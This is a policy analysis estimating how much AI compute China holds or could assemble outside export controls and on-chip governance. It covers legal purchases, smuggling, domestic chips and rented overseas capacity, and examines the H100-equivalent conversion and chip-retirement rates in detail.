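# Estimating the total AI compute China could assemble outside governed channels

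## What the estimate is for and what it counts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Developers need thousands of these chips to train an advanced model, and only a few factories make the high-end ones. Governments that want to slow or supervise AI development have therefore tended to start with the chips. The United States has restricted the sale of its best chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have also proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that would let someone verify its location or limit what its owner does with it.

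Some computing power, or "compute", falls outside both kinds of policy. Nvidia sold China large numbers of chips while the rules allowed it, smugglers have brought in more, Chinese companies make their own, and Chinese developers rent time on chips in other countries. Analysts have tried to add up these sources, and nearly all published work concerns China. The broadest public count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e, a unit that measures chips as multiples of one Nvidia H100), with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

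The estimate is meant to show how much compute a determined government could still use if every advanced chip sold from next year on carried a governance feature or needed a properly enforced licence, and whether it could train a frontier model with that compute. A frontier model is one about as capable as the best in the world.

### Training runs and the chips they need

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Engineers rate a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second, and a training run (the long computation that produces a model) by its total FLOP. The two are related as follows:

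total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chips sustain on average. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a hundred thousand would perform about 3 × 10^26. Up to a point, fewer chips can do the same work by running for longer, so half as many would take twice as long.

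The chips also have to work together. A cluster is a group of chips joined by links fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once, so ten thousand chips scattered over a hundred buildings do not necessarily form one. Distributed training, which splits a run between sites, weakens this limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, already worried that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run.

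In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Even the larger figure is less than 4% of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, so by chip count alone China has far more than it needs to train a frontier model. But that count overstates the compute available for training, because it includes many slow chips, the chips belong to many different owners, and much of the capacity is busy serving customers.

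### Why the chips already in use matter

Analysts distinguish the stock of chips, those held at a given date, from the flow, those added over a period. Most governance proposals act on the flow. In one scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip proves its location by exchanging messages with servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server, and a secret key stored in the chip authenticates the reply. Anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), pairs the AI chip with a secure processor that can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Both are inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

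A rule requiring such features would not, by itself, affect chips already installed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips, followed by a recall of some of them for retrofitting. It predicts that the census could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centres and already keep records for export control. This argument applies much better to Microsoft or Google than to China. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and a Huawei chip sold inside China generates no American export paperwork. The FlexHEG paper acknowledges that governments could press companies to falsify their records and that perfect coverage is impractical.

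*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds that inspectors could mostly locate undeclared data centres down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody were hiding them. With active concealment, facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could go undetected. Barnett thinks a frontier run may need a cluster of about that size. ChinaTalk's 90% interval is 3 million H100e wide, thirty times the largest of those facilities, so an inspector who relied on it could not tell whether a frontier-sized cluster was missing from China's declared total.

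### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, imposed the first broad licence requirement on advanced chips. It defined the restricted chips by arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted A100 and H100 but slower connections between chips. In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the terms, with effect from 17 November, to cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but high memory bandwidth, making it good at running trained models (inference).

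In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026, loosened the rules again. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell H200-class chips to China. It now reviews them case by case, provided that, among other conditions, shipments to China stay below half of those to American customers and an independent US laboratory tests the chips before export. Sales have still been slow. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* describes American conditions that make approval difficult and a reported reluctance in Beijing to buy. Nvidia's faster Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

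The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. From 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply data centres anywhere that give Chinese-headquartered companies a significant volume of computing power. It also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files the required reports.

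### Where the boundary runs

The ungoverned pool is all the AI compute a state can use that either has no working governance feature on the chip or is not covered by effective licensing.

By the on-chip test, nearly everything China uses today belongs in the pool. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of verification methods still needed years of research, and the conditions BIS set for the H200 do not include any. The laboratory checks that speed and memory match the application, and it is allowed to test a sample from each batch. Once the chip is in a Chinese server, BIS relies on the buyer's promises about security and who may log in. H20s that Nvidia shipped before April 2025 did not have to meet even these conditions. An H20 or H200 that reached China legally is therefore governed if the test is whether Washington permitted the sale, but ungoverned if the test is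 whether anyone outside China can see or limit its use. The totals in circulation include these chips, which is necessary for estimating what China could train, although a study of evasion of US law would leave them out.

The word "effective" matters because a licence does not by itself ensure that a chip is used as declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls assume officials can verify how a buyer uses a chip, detect diversion (when a chip is redirected from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one) and block equivalent access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

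Rented chips are harder to classify. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in the Korea Times article, shortly before the November rule. A customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, without anyone having broken the rules. But a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to import the same chips, as BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that guidance. The November rule narrows the gap between the two cases by giving data centres that already serve large Chinese customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster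 considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

A rented chip is therefore ungoverned only until someone checks the tenant or cuts off the tenant's access. An estimate from early 2026 that counts rented capacity in full may overstate what Chinese firms can rent a year later, even if all the chips stay where they are.

### Four parts, under different hands

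ChinaTalk divides China's compute into four parts. They differ in size, and they also differ in who could take them away.

| Part of the pool | ChinaTalk's median, H100e (90% range) | Who holds the chips | Who could restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | Chinese firms | Washington or Beijing, for new purchases only |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (193,500–1,345,000) | Chinese buyers, supplied through brokers | US prosecutors, server makers and transit countries, for new shipments only |
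| Made in China | 904,000 (560,000–1,100,000) | Chinese firms | Beijing; foreign suppliers of memory and equipment can slow output |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 (600,000–1,800,000) | Data-centre operators outside China | The operator, the host government or Washington, at any time |

The legally bought chips are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies and analysts can estimate unit numbers from their filings. Washington can control only future deliveries of these chips, but Chinese buyers take that control seriously. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate over the H200, found commentators worried about making the country's AI development depend on a supply that Washington could restrict at will.

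Smuggled chips come to light mainly when something goes wrong, through indictments and investigative reporting. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, compared with ChinaTalk's 452,000, and allows that investigators and journalists may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diversion. Enforcement has to happen before the chips reach China, because reselling export-controlled chips is not illegal there.

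Chinese-made chips fall between these two. Company reports and stock-market prospectuses give a fair idea of how many chips Huawei and its smaller rivals have shipped, but how well the chips perform in practice is much less certain. American officials cannot stop Huawei from selling to Alibaba, so their leverage is over the inputs Huawei needs to make chips. In a separate analysis of Huawei, Epoch AI found that production was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside the processor, and estimated that the company would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

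Rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total, at about 36%, and the part outsiders can see least. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese-headquartered firms, and none would answer. Its figure comes from a simulation over known projects, such as ByteDance's use of an Oracle facility in Johor, plus an allowance for undiscovered arrangements. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects a smaller share, a quarter by the end of 2026 and perhaps a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Neither estimate uses customer records, which only the data-centre operators have.

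### From what China has to what it could assemble

All of these figures describe chips that Chinese firms hold or use at around one date. The policy question is how much compute a government could assemble for a given purpose if it decided to. That amount can be larger or smaller than what firms hold or use.

The total could be larger because a government that sees restrictions coming has time to add to its stock. Barnett expects that states anticipating a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile compute in advance. The rate of acquisition then matters as much as the existing stock. Epoch AI's central estimates show smuggling rising from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, so with a year's warning, China could add nearly half a million H100e through smuggling alone at the 2025 rate. It might well add less, since American prosecutors have disrupted several of the larger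 operations.

The total could also be smaller. If foreign governments cut off every rented chip, about 1.8 million H100e would remain inside China, based on ChinaTalk's medians. Beijing could in principle order domestic companies to hand over that capacity, which would disrupt whatever services they were running on it, but it could not order an operator in Johor to do the same. Some of the chips inside the country may also be hard to use in large clusters because Nvidia would not service smuggled ones. ChinaTalk also does not deduct chips that have burned out.

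## Putting unlike chips into one unit

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e measures computing power, not the number of chips. The legally bought and Chinese-made chips in its count number about 4.4 million but convert to less than 1.4 million H100e because most are much slower than an H100. The total therefore depends on the conversion rates as well as the chip counts, and each rate reflects only the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

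### The conversion

ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's method:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

A chip's H100 equivalent is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. An A100 peaks at 624 trillion, so it counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or 0.32 of an H100. "8-bit" means that the chip stores each number using eight binary digits. AI chips can also work with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process, and the newest ones can use 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster.

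ChinaTalk lists units and H100e for each model, and dividing one by the other gives the rate it used:

| Chip | Units | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 |

The Nvidia rates are fairly firm, but Huawei's are less so because its chips come with several conflicting specifications. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found 16-bit speeds for the 910B between 280 and 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version, and assumed its 8-bit speed was double that. A 910B is therefore worth 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100, so the same 600,000 chips could be anything from 170,000 to 243,000 H100e. They found no published 8-bit speed for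 the 910C and assumed 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI avoided that assumption in its later report on Huawei by dividing the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's, which gives about 0.8.

### What the conversion leaves out

The H20 is the clearest example of a chip this method undervalues. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip must read the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, from its memory. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip reads all of them for every token, an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes per second, can produce at most 48 tokens per second in any one conversation. An H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so it can produce up to 57, even though it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 does worse when a user submits a long new document, because processing it, a stage called prefill, needs far more arithmetic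 for each byte read. ChinaTalk still considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users.

Two chips with the same H100e value can also have quite different memory. The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, according to the Institute for Progress. But the H200 runs models better because it has more advanced high-bandwidth memory, in six stacks rather than the H100's five. Huawei's two Ascend 950 models, the 950PR and 950DT, also share a compute die, but the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. Memory capacity matters as well as bandwidth, because a chip serving long conversations has to store intermediate results for each of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes operators moving some of those results to slower memory or disks when space runs out.

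The conversion leaves out the links between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower connections. The same omission may understate Huawei's chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in one fast network, equal to about 295 H100e at ChinaTalk's rate. A standard Nvidia Blackwell rack joins 72 chips, equal to 180 H100e at ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 per B200. However, each Nvidia chip has more than twice the link speed, and Huawei's system takes up 16 racks. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge its coming 8,192-chip version.

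The conversion rate also depends on number format. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions across a wide range. Its assumed 8-bit speed is for integers, but training mostly requires floating-point arithmetic. A developer who trains in 8-bit floating point gets 1,979 trillion operations per second from an H100, but has to run the 910C in 16-bit at about 800 trillion. For that developer, a 910C is worth 0.4 of an H100, about half the rate in the table. Huawei's newer 950 supports floating-point formats smaller than 16 bits.

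Software may matter more than any of these. Epoch AI cites tests on one type of Nvidia rack in which one program for serving models produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

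### How China compares in other units

Epoch AI's 2026 forecast for Huawei shows how much the choice of unit matters. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many. Measured in H100e, Epoch expects 880,000 from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's.

Analysts can also measure chips by memory bandwidth, dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's. Epoch AI calculates worldwide totals by multiplying quarterly shipments by each model's bandwidth, using an average where versions differ and none clearly dominated sales. It estimates that Huawei will ship 0.3 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents in 2026, or 1.4% of Nvidia's output. That figure includes only the chips Huawei could build with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, about 240,000 of its 1.5 million, so it isn't comparable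 to the 4% figure, which covers a different set of chips. Measured by arithmetic, the same 240,000 chips would equal about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, so Huawei's share is almost three times larger when measured by bandwidth.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to include 750,000 950PRs with 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth each, 430,000 910Cs with 3.2, and 320,000 950DTs with 4. Their combined bandwidth is roughly 3.9 million terabytes per second, about 6% of what Epoch AI's estimates imply for Nvidia. Huawei is still far behind, but by less than the H100e comparison suggests.

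Other estimates, including some forecasts of how much compute China will acquire in 2026, use Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, the B300, as the unit. B300-equivalents are easier to relate to the data centres American companies are building now. But the conversion depends heavily on the number format, because Blackwell chips are especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 peaks at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 2 quadrillion, so one B300 equals almost seven Ascend 950s in that format. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026 with Blackwell chips rated in 8-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much with them rated in 4-bit.

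The newest alternative on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page is the Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when a model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on memory size and bandwidth, links between chips and support for low-precision number formats, as well as arithmetic speed.

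On this index, one GB300, the version of the B300 sold in Nvidia's large rack systems, counts as eight H200s. Its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold on the index (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity on the index and 50% in 8-bit operations. Chinese firms have Blackwell chips only through smuggling or renting. Counting by the index would therefore probably make smuggled and rented compute look larger relative to legally bought chips, and make China as a whole look further behind.

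The index ignores software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half the predicted load. Benchmarks on real systems include the effects of software, but their results can also depend on how well each system was tuned. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reported that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents per chip and an H200 only 1.4, a ratio of 41, compared with 8 on the index. Tuning may explain some of the difference. Artificial Analysis, which runs a benchmark of this kind, discloses that Nvidia submitted the GB300 set-up in its first results, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up itself.

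### Rated and realised performance

All the units so far, apart from the benchmarks, are based on specifications, which can differ considerably from what a chip achieves in use. The best-known figure for a Chinese chip is that the Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance. It comes from DeepSeek's researchers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% Nvidia H100 inference performance*. They measured only inference, and they thought that hand-tuning Huawei's software could raise the result. For training, the same article describes reliability over long runs as a critical weakness of Chinese processors.

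The 60% figure has become less precise as others have repeated it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire states it in three ways: the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, the H100 is 60% better than the 910C, and the 910C performs 60% as well as an H200. The second is close to the first, since it would make the 910C 62.5% as good as an H100. The third would imply a faster 910C, because the H200 runs models faster than the H100.

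If a 910C is worth 60% of an H100, ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. If every Chinese-made chip fell short of its specification by the same proportion, the domestic part of the pool would drop from 904,000 to about 707,000 H100e and the total by about 7%. Nobody has published comparable tests for most of those chips, so the real shortfall could be larger or smaller. In an earlier analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI similarly found that Chinese chips were catching up on paper but expected developers to pay more to train on them.

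The 60% figure already compares the 910C's performance in use with the H100's. The H100 also runs below its peak speed, and the utilisation term in the training formula accounts for that. Multiplying the 910C's rate of 0.77 by 60% therefore discounts the chip twice. The result, 0.46, would wrongly remove another 90,000 H100e from the total.

### Training, inference and careless conversions

H100e is the better unit for estimating what China could train, since a training run is mostly a large amount of arithmetic. It works best when the analyst treats weak links between chips and unreliable chips as separate problems and uses the number format the developer would train in. Using 8-bit floating point would cut the value of ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs from about 500,000 H100e to about 260,000.

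Memory bandwidth or the Inference Performance Index is more useful for estimating how many users or agents China could serve. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* likewise describes Nvidia as furthest ahead in training and Huawei as more competitive where memory is the limit. Bandwidth is simpler, and analysts can calculate it from published specifications. The index covers more of what affects performance, but it assumes one workload, and the chips would rank differently for a service that answers short questions.

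Conversion mistakes can be hard to spot in a large total. ChinaTalk describes AMD's MI308X as equivalent to the H20 but counts 32,500 of them as 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each, which is more than four times the H20's rate. At the H20's rate, they would come to about 4,900 H100e. Selling China a chip as fast as the higher rate implies would also have been hard to reconcile with the export rules of the time. The error, if it is one, is tiny next to the total of 2.8 million.

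Converting a finished total from one unit to another can cause much larger errors, because the right multiplier depends on which chips make up the total. China's H20s come to about 224,000 H100e but 1.8 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents, eight times as many. For the 910C, the multiplier is only about 1.2. An analyst estimating China's inference capacity has to go back to the number of chips of each model and convert those counts.

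## Chips China bought legally

By early 2026, Chinese companies had legally bought almost 2 million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to ChinaTalk. Most of those chips are slow, so they total only about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The purchases fell into three periods, each of which ended with a new American restriction.

| Period of legal sale | Chip | Units | H100e |
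|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| | AMD MI250X | about 3,000 | 582 |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| | Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

The unrounded figures come out of a model and are much less precise than they look.

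Only the A100s and MI250Xs, about 14% of the total in H100e, were standard products that Nvidia and AMD sold worldwide before the controls. The companies designed the rest to stay within US export limits.

China's legal purchases grew after the first controls. In the year or so that the A800 and H800 were on sale, Chinese companies bought about 155,000 H100e, more than twice as many as in the previous two years combined. Rising demand explains part of the increase, since few buyers wanted AI chips when the A100 came out in 2020.

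The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips in the table but less than half of the H100e, because each one counts as only 0.15 of an H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, an H100 is between 3.3 and 6.69 times as fast as an H20, depending on which AI number format is used. H100e uses the 8-bit comparison, which gives 6.69, the ratio least favorable to the H20. At 3.3, the same H20s would count as about 450,000 H100e, nearly as much as the whole legal total. Chinese companies have reportedly trained models on H20s, and a letter to the Commerce Department from John Moolenaar, who chaired the House of Representatives' China committee, cited Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as an example.

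### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not publish unit sales for each model, so the figures ChinaTalk uses are estimates based on revenue. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data amounts to:

number of chips = Nvidia's compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from AI chips and servers, called compute revenue, separately from its networking revenue. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then estimates each chip model's share of the remaining revenue mainly from Nvidia's statements to investors, and chip prices from press and analyst reports.

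The H20 count can be reproduced by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2024 to January 2025 was $102.3 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. At Epoch AI's central 2024 price of about $12,200, that is 1.09 million chips. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025, which adds 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's central price of about $11,400 for that period. The total is 1.49 million, almost exactly the figure in the table. Reuters also reported an analyst estimate of about 1 million H20s in 2024, but this is not a fully independent check because Epoch AI used the same report in choosing its price.

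The October 2023 rule reduced the compute Chinese buyers got for their money. At the same Epoch AI average prices, what they spent on H20s would have bought about 650,000 H100e in H100s instead of 224,000.

The A800 and H800 are harder to count because Nvidia has never disclosed revenue for either. Epoch AI infers their combined revenue from China's share of data-centre sales, about 19% at the time, and then divides it between the two models. An error in that division has little effect on the total, because an H800 costs about two and a half times as much as an A800 and counts for about three times as many H100e. Moving $1 billion from A800s to H800s adds fewer than 10,000 H100e.

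Estimates for individual quarters are less certain than the totals. For the second quarter of 2023, Epoch AI estimates 26,235 A800s at $12,000 each, with a range of 20,136 to 34,327.

Nvidia has provided one check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are about 7% too high and 15% too low. But Huang excluded China from both numbers, so they do not directly test the estimates for the A800, H800 or H20.

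### Which figures are least certain

ChinaTalk has the least confidence in the A100 and MI250X figures. Nvidia sold the same A100 everywhere, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and nearly all of them went there. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's separate data on who owns the world's chips assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of A100s before the controls. If ChinaTalk's figure of 197,789 A100s corresponds to the middle of that range, the true number could be between about 132,000 and 264,000.

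Estimates of legal purchases also depend on the starting date. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020, but Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia sales only go back to 2022. Its median for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, compared with about 441,000 for the Nvidia chips in ChinaTalk's count. A100s sold in 2020 and 2021 might account for the difference.

Uncertainty about the H20's price seems to widen ChinaTalk's overall range more than uncertainty about the A100, which ChinaTalk names as the main source. Doubling China's share of A100 sales from 10% to 20% adds only about 42,000 H100e, because an A100 has so little computing power compared with an H100. China's H20 spending bought about 1.24 million chips (186,000 H100e) at the highest prices Epoch AI considers plausible and about 1.79 million (268,000 H100e) at the lowest, a gap of more than 80,000 H100e. The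 H800's price, somewhere between $25,000 and $35,000, moves the total by about another 40,000 H100e. The A100 count is the least certain in percentage terms, but better price data for the H20 would narrow the total more.

Epoch AI's count of Chinese H20s may be slightly too high. In the last quarter of H20 sales, Nvidia sold about $500 million of them to a customer outside China, and Epoch AI counts these as Chinese for simplicity. They amount to about 44,000 chips, or less than 7,000 H100e.

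ChinaTalk's H20 count also stops in April 2025. Washington reopened H20 sales that July and promised to license AMD's MI308 too (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Any chips delivered after that would add to the total, but Beijing's own restrictions probably kept the number small.

### How many of the old chips still work

Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts chips that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* justifies this by arguing that sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the cumulative total. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but less so for China's legal purchases, which almost stopped in April 2025. At the end of 2026, the average A100 in China will be about five years old, the average A800 or H800 about three and a half, and the average H20 a little over two.

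Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years. If every chip lasted six years, almost the whole stock would still be running at the end of 2026. If every chip lasted three years, all the A100s, A800s and H800s would have stopped working by then, leaving at most 245,000 H100e.

Chips fail or go out of use gradually, so the table below applies a constant yearly loss rate to each group from the middle of its sales period to the end of 2026. These rates are assumptions.

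| Yearly loss | A100 and MI250X | A800 and H800 | H20 and MI308X | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,000 | 155,000 | 245,000 | 463,000 |
| 5% | 49,000 | 129,000 | 218,000 | 396,000 |
| 10% | 37,000 | 107,000 | 193,000 | 338,000 |
| 20% | 21,000 | 71,000 | 148,000 | 240,000 |

Even a 5% loss brings the total down to the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. A 10% loss removes about 125,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the legal stock but less than 5% of ChinaTalk's total for all sources.

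The evidence favours the lower retirement rates. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that, in February 2026, Nvidia executives said much of the company's six-year-old Ampere generation, which includes the A100, was still sold out in the cloud. Chinese companies have fewer alternatives than American ones, so they have more reason to keep old chips running. Epoch AI's assumption that the American cloud company CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 points to a higher rate, but that fleet included many weaker graphics cards. Epoch AI assumes no retirements at CoreWeave in 2026 because demand for older chips is strong.

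Repairs may be a bigger problem in China than elsewhere. Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, so owners of legal ones are better placed, but a replacement A100 or H800 would presumably need the same export licence as a new one. Some owners may have to strip parts from some of their machines to keep the others running.

### Approved, shipped and installed in 2026

ChinaTalk left out orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X because their regulatory status was still unresolved. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so a modest number of them would add more compute than all of China's A100s. Whether they belong in the count depends on whether they have been approved (BIS has licensed their export), shipped (the seller has delivered them) or installed (they are running in a data centre).

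The approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence data. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. ByteDance and Tencent, or their subsidiaries, could each buy about 75,000 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy about 25,000 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

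The approved chips would have roughly tripled China's legal stock if they had all arrived, but few had by mid-July. The orders in the licence data are marked "not shipped", and Outlook India cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial".

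Deliveries then picked up for a few months. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the roughly $27,000 per chip that IFP gives for Chinese orders, that is at most about 89,000 chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which fits a total in the tens of thousands.

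The same article reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. This is much harder to reconcile with the other figures. Kessler's "very few" in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of these chips would have had to arrive later. They would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia reported selling in the quarter. They would also use up nearly every H200 licence in the committee's data, since at least 225,000 of the approvals are for AMD's chips.

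One possible explanation is that Nvidia or its distributors moved stock to Hong Kong before selling it. IFP estimates that Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s in stock in March, and Nvidia records revenue only when it delivers to a customer. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

Some of the chips Nvidia sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's customers are often server manufacturers, and that chips can take weeks or months after delivery to become part of a working cluster. Some of the 89,000 could be among those in Hong Kong.

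The reported sales support at most an extra 89,000 H100e for late 2026. With the 463,000 in the first table, the total is about 550,000 before any losses, or about 485,000 if 5% of the older chips have been lost each year. The chips in Hong Kong would more than double either total if Beijing let them in.

### The 678,000 chips in IDC's count

The market research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Nvidia delivered almost no H200s in those months. IDC did not say which models it counted or whether they included Blackwell chips smuggled into the country.

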